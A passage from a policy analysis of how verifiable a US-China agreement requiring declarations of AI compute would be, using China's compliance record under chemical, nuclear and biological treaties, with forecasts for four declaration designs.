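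None of this needs new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. A more demanding system, with destructive testing of sample chips and monitoring designed to detect active deception, is not yet feasible.

### What the meter misses

The power check works only at sites that China has declared. Small undeclared sites would matter if the agreement limited training. Scher and colleagues, who would set the limit at 10^24 calculations, estimate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach it. At the same efficiency, 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days, and 100,000 would take less than three hours.

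A site with 1,000 chips would be hard to find. Its cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. Large data centres are much easier to spot, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government is actively hiding a site, outsiders can't rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they call a site at the top of that range difficult to conceal.

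Even so, a register of the large sites would have some use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a government with small secret data centres would still want to use its monitored ones, because they have most of the computing power. With a register in place, the government would have to choose between working faster at the monitored sites and keeping the work secret at the small ones.

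The draft treaty also provides for challenge inspections, but its rules might let China stop one. An Executive Council would approve the inspections. It would at first have only China and the United States as members, and it could take "proactive" decisions only by consensus. If approving an inspection counts as a proactive decision, either country could block a visit to its own territory. No single country can do that under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

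Even at a declared site, a power meter can't show what the chips are doing. The same 140 MW could train a new model or serve customers of an existing one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to collect evidence from the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that its operator can show that it ran no undeclared work. The method isn't designed to find undeclared clusters.

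*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It is much less optimistic about AI inside weapons, where inspectors would have to examine the weapons themselves.

### Smuggled and rented chips

A chemical company risks little by declaring 300 tonnes of phosgene, because owning it is legal. But an honest declaration of chips could get China's suppliers into trouble.

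The detail that makes the register easy to check would also help the United States enforce its export controls. If China declared 50,000 B200s, which the United States has not licensed for sale there, American officials would know that somebody had smuggled them or otherwise broken the export rules. With the serial numbers, they could ask Nvidia who first bought each chip, then investigate the dealers in between. That would help them close the route through which Chinese companies got the chips.

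China could leave smuggled chips out of its declaration, but the declaration would then be incomplete from the start. An agreement could make China less tempted to omit them by granting an amnesty for chips already in the country, or by letting only an international secretariat see the serial numbers. Washington would be reluctant to accept an amnesty, because it would reward smuggling.

Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres outside China and use them over the internet. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect three days later and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed".

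Under the draft treaty, each state would register the clusters on its own territory, so China would not have to list a data centre in Malaysia that a Chinese company rented. But it would have to report large training runs by any organisation within its jurisdiction, which might include that company's work abroad. Such a report could now show the Commerce Department which foreign data centre to investigate, whereas before November the business it described could have been legal.

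Losing overseas chips could seriously hurt the companies that use them. Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses them entirely, according to unnamed sources quoted by The Business Times in November.

American policy also changes often. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai after the May summit in Beijing described Washington as torn between protecting its technological lead and keeping foreign markets. A Chinese official filling in the register would have to consider both the current rules and how a future American administration might use the register. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the November meeting.

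### Chip plants and military users

China would have reasons to protect its production figures even without smuggling. A plant makes chips on round slices of silicon called wafers, and its yield is the share of those chips that work. Suppose a plant processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 chips, and ships 180,000 working chips. Its yield is 180,000 / 600,000 = 30%.

If China declared a low yield, it would be telling Washington that the controls on chip-making equipment were working, while a high yield would give American officials a reason to tighten them. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build up its own chip industry, and that it was "probably many years behind". The qualification suggests that he would find the production figures useful.

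An agreement could require less of China by counting only finished chips as they leave the packaging plant. Inspectors would not need to know how many wafers had gone in, though analysts who learned that number elsewhere could still estimate the yield. Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin with fabrication, because uncounted chips could go to an undeclared site.

A rule based on the number of chips would cover an army's data centre as well as a company's, so China's policy of military-civil fusion would not by itself create a loophole. But if the register also named the main users, China would have to reveal which companies' data centres served its armed forces. The United States might then impose sanctions on those companies, and in a war it might attack the sites. The Pentagon and the American intelligence agencies would have to list their own data centres in return, and they would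 probably object too.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to leave out export controls and cover only a modest exchange of technical practices. That may well be the best way to keep the present dialogue going, but it would not work for a compute declaration, which would have to list the chips that the controls cover.

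### What China says about verification

China's public position broadly favours international rules for AI. In Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, while President Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing supports the talks with the US agreed in September. China has also promoted a new international body for AI, and China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported that an agreement on one was signed in July.

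These statements concern cooperation and human control, and they don't commit China to registering its chips or allowing inspections of its data centres. Beijing's complaints are more specific. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attacked a declaration by the United States and nine partners on securing their supply chains. It called the group an exclusive circle that was politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. A government that sees American chip policy this way is unlikely to treat a register of its chips as a neutral safety measure.

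ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that critics argue Beijing will use AI talks as cover for objecting to export controls. It also notes that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation at the only round of talks in 2024, which achieved little. The criticism has some force, but China would have good reason to raise export controls in any negotiation about declaring chips, even if it fully intended to comply.

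American commitment is doubtful too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observed that Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal result of the May summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement.

Chinese scholars have gone further than their government. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argued for evidence over assurances in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that the other side can check, through oversight, technical proofs or the computing infrastructure itself. It says that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities. The Chinese researchers do not speak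 for Beijing, but their participation suggests that scholars in China can discuss verification openly with foreigners.

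## How far the record predicts declarations of AI compute

Nobody has yet seen China declare its AI compute, so any forecast has to rest on its behaviour under other agreements. That inference is sound only if outsiders know the record well enough to learn from it, the record shows a stable pattern, the pattern has identifiable causes, and those causes also apply to AI chips.

Each of the four premises is plausible, but it is less likely that all of them are true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8^4, or about 41%. This is a reason to treat the forecast as tentative, but 41% is not the probability that the forecast is right, since it could come true even if the argument for it fails.

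### What outsiders know

Outsiders know much more about whether China submits declarations than about what the declarations contain. A sceptic could say that the good part of the record is mostly that China submits them on time, which a dishonest government could also do.

The public record can't establish whether China's declarations are honest, but it can be used to forecast conduct that outsiders see, such as whether China files declarations at all and which sites it opens to inspectors. Negotiators need to know that before they worry about the serial numbers of individual chips.

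A forecast has to start from the duties most like the proposed duty to declare AI compute, because combining the whole record into one grade would be a mistake. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that nobody can measure how well states keep their agreements in general. They asked how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Similarly, no formula can settle how many punctual chemical declarations make up for eight missing plutonium reports.

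### What a clean inspection adds

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a state is honest and that it is concealing something. An honest state always passes inspection. A concealing state passes 90% of the time, because inspectors often miss what it is hiding. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the state is honest after one pass is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5 / 0.95, or about 53%.

One passed inspection therefore hardly changes the figure. Ten would raise it to about 74% if each were an independent chance to catch the state. But the inspections are not independent, because a government that hides chips in an undeclared building can pass every inspection of its declared ones. Treating them as independent would greatly overstate the evidence from the hundreds of inspections that China says it has passed, making its honesty seem almost certain.

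Suppose instead that the observer starts with a 50% belief that the state is honest, a 25% belief that it cheats at declared sites and a 25% belief that it cheats only at undeclared sites. Enough clean inspections would practically rule out cheating at declared sites, but they would provide no evidence about undeclared ones. However many inspections the state passed, the observer's belief in its honesty could not rise above 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 67%. Raising it further would take other evidence, such as chip sales records or a challenge inspection.

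In this example, one failure would prove concealment, because honest states never fail. A real failure is weaker evidence of concealment. About half of the OPCW's industry inspections in 2024 found declarations that needed more information, and most of those states were presumably honest.

### A habit that ended

Kent's *Beyond Compliance* (2007) gives the most hopeful account of China's behaviour in international bodies. She studied its dealings with organisations such as the Conference on Disarmament and the International Monetary Fund, and concluded that taking part in them gradually socialises initially hostile states into accepting the rules. China's record under the chemical regime fits her argument well, since it built a licensing system and later a catalogue to help companies report correctly. In 2007, China was also submitting its plutonium figures within three months of the end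 of the year.

Anyone who expected China to keep reporting its plutonium stock because it had done so for years would have been badly wrong. By September 2017 it had reported for what were probably 21 successive years. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to extrapolate from a run of successes, gives the chance of another as (successes + 1) / (trials + 2), which here is 22/23, or about 96%. China did not send the next report, or any of the seven after it.

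China has kept to the narrower pattern of making binding, inspected declarations while withholding voluntary figures that would reveal its nuclear strength. However, this pattern comes from the same cases it explains, and with seven duties and half a dozen possible causes, an analyst can nearly always find some rule that fits.

Britain and France show part of the same pattern with their warheads, so the pattern is probably not an accident of China's record. A new case would be a better test, and declarations of AI compute could provide one.

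### Which causes fit

The table rates each duty on six possible causes of good or bad reporting. Military value means how much the information would help an enemy. The ratings are inferences from the cases, and no source gives them.

| Duty | Legally binding | Inspected | Others report the same | Military value | Commercial cost | Who bears the burden | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
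| Chemical industry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low | Moderate | China, like all members | Filed on time, admitted inspectors |
| Past chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low, if the programme had ended | Low | China | Declared factories; a possible transfer remains unexplained |
| Abandoned Japanese weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, Japan does | Low | Low | Mainly Japan | Reported finds, gave access |
| Safeguards | Only for facilities China offers | Two facilities in 2024 | Partly | Low at offered facilities, higher elsewhere | Moderate | China | Offered 30 facilities, left out important plants |
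| Civil plutonium | No | No | Yes | Low until about 2017, then rising | Low | China | Reported, then stopped |
| Nuclear forces | No | No | Partly | High | None | China | Described policy, gave no totals |
| Biological work | No | No | Just over half of members | Possibly high at military laboratories | Low | China | Reported every year, allegedly with gaps |

Civil plutonium comes closest to an experiment. When China stopped reporting its stock, reporting was still voluntary, the form was as easy to fill in as before, and nearly all the other governments kept reporting. The main change was that China's stock was about to grow from kilograms to tonnes. China's relations with Washington were also getting worse, but Russia kept reporting when its own relations with Washington were much worse. This makes military value the best-supported of the six causes, though the evidence is a single case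 that China has never explained.

The biological reports show that China can keep submitting voluntary reports that nobody checks for decades, though these don't reveal a growing total, as declarations of AI compute might. If the American charges are right, China kept reporting but left out military laboratories, which also suggests that military value affects what it declares.

Some of the other causes look weaker. China let inspectors see its own former weapons factories as well as Japan's shells, so it doesn't give access only when a rival bears the burden. It also accepted chemical inspections that took up its companies' time and put their trade secrets at some risk. It stopped its plutonium reports even though the arrangement was reciprocal.

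The effects of legal force and inspection are much harder to separate, because China's chemical declarations are both legally required and inspected, while its voluntary reports are neither. China's Additional Protocol would be the best test, because it obliges China to report some nuclear dealings but gives inspectors no right to visit. Those reports are confidential, however, so outsiders can't judge their quality.

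The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set binding limits on warships but had no inspections. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, describe how several governments broke it. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. One treaty from a century ago is weak evidence about China, but it suggests that a legal obligation alone may not keep declarations correct when the weapons matter.

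### Easy promises

Downs and colleagues made a larger point that threatens any forecast based on compliance. States choose what they sign, so a government may have an excellent record because it has only made promises that were easy to keep. Downs and colleagues compared this to a school board member who supports cuts to music budgets. She finds that orchestras in her district, which now rehearse much less, make about as many mistakes at concerts as those in a rival district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

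"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (1996) defines the "depth" of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, for example, froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers, but the United States was building none at the time and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started.

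Treaties that require bigger changes from states need stronger enforcement. In one model of two countries cutting tariffs, a 5% cut holds if each side would punish cheating for two periods. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty.

The objection applies to China's chemical record, though not completely. By its own account, China had no chemical weapons left to give up in 1997, so the ban itself required little of it. Opening more than a thousand industrial sites to possible inspection was more demanding. In the nuclear case, China openly chose lighter obligations by writing its own list of facilities and leaving visits out of its Additional Protocol.

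Chayes and Chayes take a kinder view of states, but their work leads to a similar forecast. They stress that governments negotiate for years to make a treaty fit their interests, and that officials then follow the rules largely because bureaucracies operate by rules. Together, the two accounts suggest, by inference, that China would resist declaring compute mainly during the negotiations, bargaining for exemptions, long notice and few visits, and would then mostly comply with whatever obligations remained.

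### Mistakes and security fears

Some gaps in declarations aren't deliberate. Chayes and Chayes think states more often fall short because a treaty is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to carry it out, or the changes it requires take time. The undeclared Chinese drug factory could fit the first two explanations. The plutonium reports don't fit any of them, because they require only one page from a government that can survey its whole chemical industry.

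A compute agreement would often be ambiguous. Suppose it covers any cluster larger than 16 H100s, and a company has two groups of ten in neighbouring buildings. Whether they count as one cluster might depend on the cable between them. More detailed rules would help, but Chayes and Chayes warn that precision also creates loopholes. China's first declaration would probably contain many errors even if officials did their best, and so would the American one.

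Honest states also have reasons to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control needs enough openness to expose cheating but not so much that it helps an enemy. Suppose inspectors must see 60% of a country's data centres to deter cheating, while its generals think showing more than 40% would reveal too much. No level of openness meets both requirements, so the country and its rival can't make a deal even if neither wants to cheat.

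Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of concealment than it looks. If 60% of honest states and 90% of concealing states would refuse a visit to a military site, a refusal should lower the estimated probability that a state is honest only from 50% to 40%, since 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45) = 0.40.

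Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worse in closed states and at military-run sites. A Chinese military data centre would meet both conditions, but a commercial one would meet only the first. This is a better reason than any general claim about China's honesty to expect it to treat the two kinds of data centre differently.

### How compute differs

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a comparison of 24 military technologies, is the most direct challenge to applying the record to AI. It found that states could accept inspections of nuclear and chemical technology partly because those weapons have a narrow role in the armed forces, so an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about tanks or aircraft. Technologies such as drones and cyber weapons are hard to tell from civilian ones and are used throughout the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors would have to look closely,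 and would see too much of what states want to keep secret. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have the same problem.

If they are right, China's chemical record is a poor guide to AI. However, their forecast concerns limits on military AI systems, where inspectors might need to examine software. A register of chips avoids part of that difficulty because it counts hardware whatever its use. Their study also leaves out parts of weapons, such as microprocessors, so it doesn't test such a register. Still, they say that most of the technologies they left out would also be in wide use, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. Inspectors counting chips would also still need to enter buildings that hold other people's secrets.

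*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technical methods that don't work yet. An agreement in the next few years would therefore need more access than a later one, and neither government is used to giving it.

China's record might be least reassuring on the most important compute declaration, the one a state makes of its existing chips when it joins an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under control through these declarations. If inspectors then tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only at the start. The closest precedent is therefore China's one-off declaration of its past chemical weapons, not its yearly reports on industry. The United States did not accept most of that declaration until 2011.

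The parties to a compute agreement could not wait that long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed development would advance faster the later it started. In the paper's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. Monitoring strict enough to deter cheating stops being worth its cost when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, in month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it would rule the agreement out from the start.

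These figures depend on assumed payoffs and growth rates, and the model leaves out the security risk that concerns Coe and Vaynman. But speed clearly matters more for chips than for chemicals. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it will have grown by 41% by the time a year-end total is filed on 31 March. China's habit of meeting deadlines for chemical declarations would be useful, especially if filings were quarterly. A long interruption in inspections, such as the one at Haerbaling during the pandemic, could outlast the period in which the other side could respond.

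China's relative weakness may also reduce its interest in signing. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up with the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that China has about 6% of the world's frontier AI chips. A register would confirm how far behind China is, though Beijing would also learn more about the American total.

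### Forecasts for four designs

The forecasts below are inferences that no source makes, and the percentages are rough judgements. Each forecast covers the first five years. The first three rows apply only if China has already agreed to the design. The last row is about whether China would agree to one if the United States proposed it.

| Design | Forecast | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
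| Voluntary national totals | China never gives a chip count by type, or gives one and later stops | 75% | Five yearly counts by chip type in a row |
| Binding civilian declarations, without inspectors | China files on time but leaves out large sites that also serve the armed forces | 60% | Two late filings, or a list that includes all the large shared sites known to other governments |
| Inspected civilian declarations | China admits inspectors to declared sites on schedule | 80% | A refusal, or a delay of more than six months without an emergency |
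| Declarations that include military compute, with inspections | China does not agree to list its military data centres and open them | 90% | China signs an agreement that requires both |

Voluntary totals would be the easiest design to agree on, since they go only a little beyond the present dialogue, in which the two governments are to "exchange views", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China would probably publish some figure, because it already advertises national targets in exaflops and large totals look impressive. It would probably be less willing to publish a count by chip type, which would reveal much more, especially while its stock is growing. Its plutonium stock was also about to grow when its plutonium reports ended. This prediction is uncertain because China might want to boast about a large stock of chips, which it would have less reason to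 do with plutonium.

Binding civilian declarations are the hardest to forecast, because nobody can see how China performs under a binding duty without inspectors. Chinese officials would very likely file on time. The most likely omissions are data centres that serve both companies and the army, since China could call them military and leave them out without technically lying. Private researchers would find this difficult to check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced about 78% of the world's frontier AI chips to an owner but located the buildings housing only 15% of them. Governments with better intelligence would have to do most of the checking.

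The forecast for inspected declarations draws more on the chemical record than the other forecasts do. China has admitted inspectors to commercial plants for more than 25 years, and large data centres are no harder to visit. It would probably insist on a limit on visits before agreeing to inspections. It would also worry about who reads the results. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each run their own effort to judge compliance and would receive the inspection findings, so Chinese officials would have to assume that American intelligence would study those findings in full.

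The 80% figure applies only to routine visits. The same draft models its challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no country has ever used the Convention's challenge inspections. China's record therefore gives almost no basis for predicting whether China would open an undeclared building at short notice.

China may never face any of these choices. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a first international AI agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. In that case, China's absence would not be evidence of how it would have behaved as a member.

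Military compute is the easiest case to forecast, because the military value of the information and the risk of inspections both give China reason to refuse. China has opened a military chemical laboratory to inspectors, but that laboratory works on protection against a weapon China says it doesn't have, whereas China wants military AI. If it agreed to list its military data centres and admit inspectors, that would be the first time it had accepted a binding, inspected duty on a military capability it is known to want to keep. Crisis communications between officers would be easier to accept, because they don't require China to list anything. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two governments agreed in September to sign a memorandum on such communications between their armed forces.
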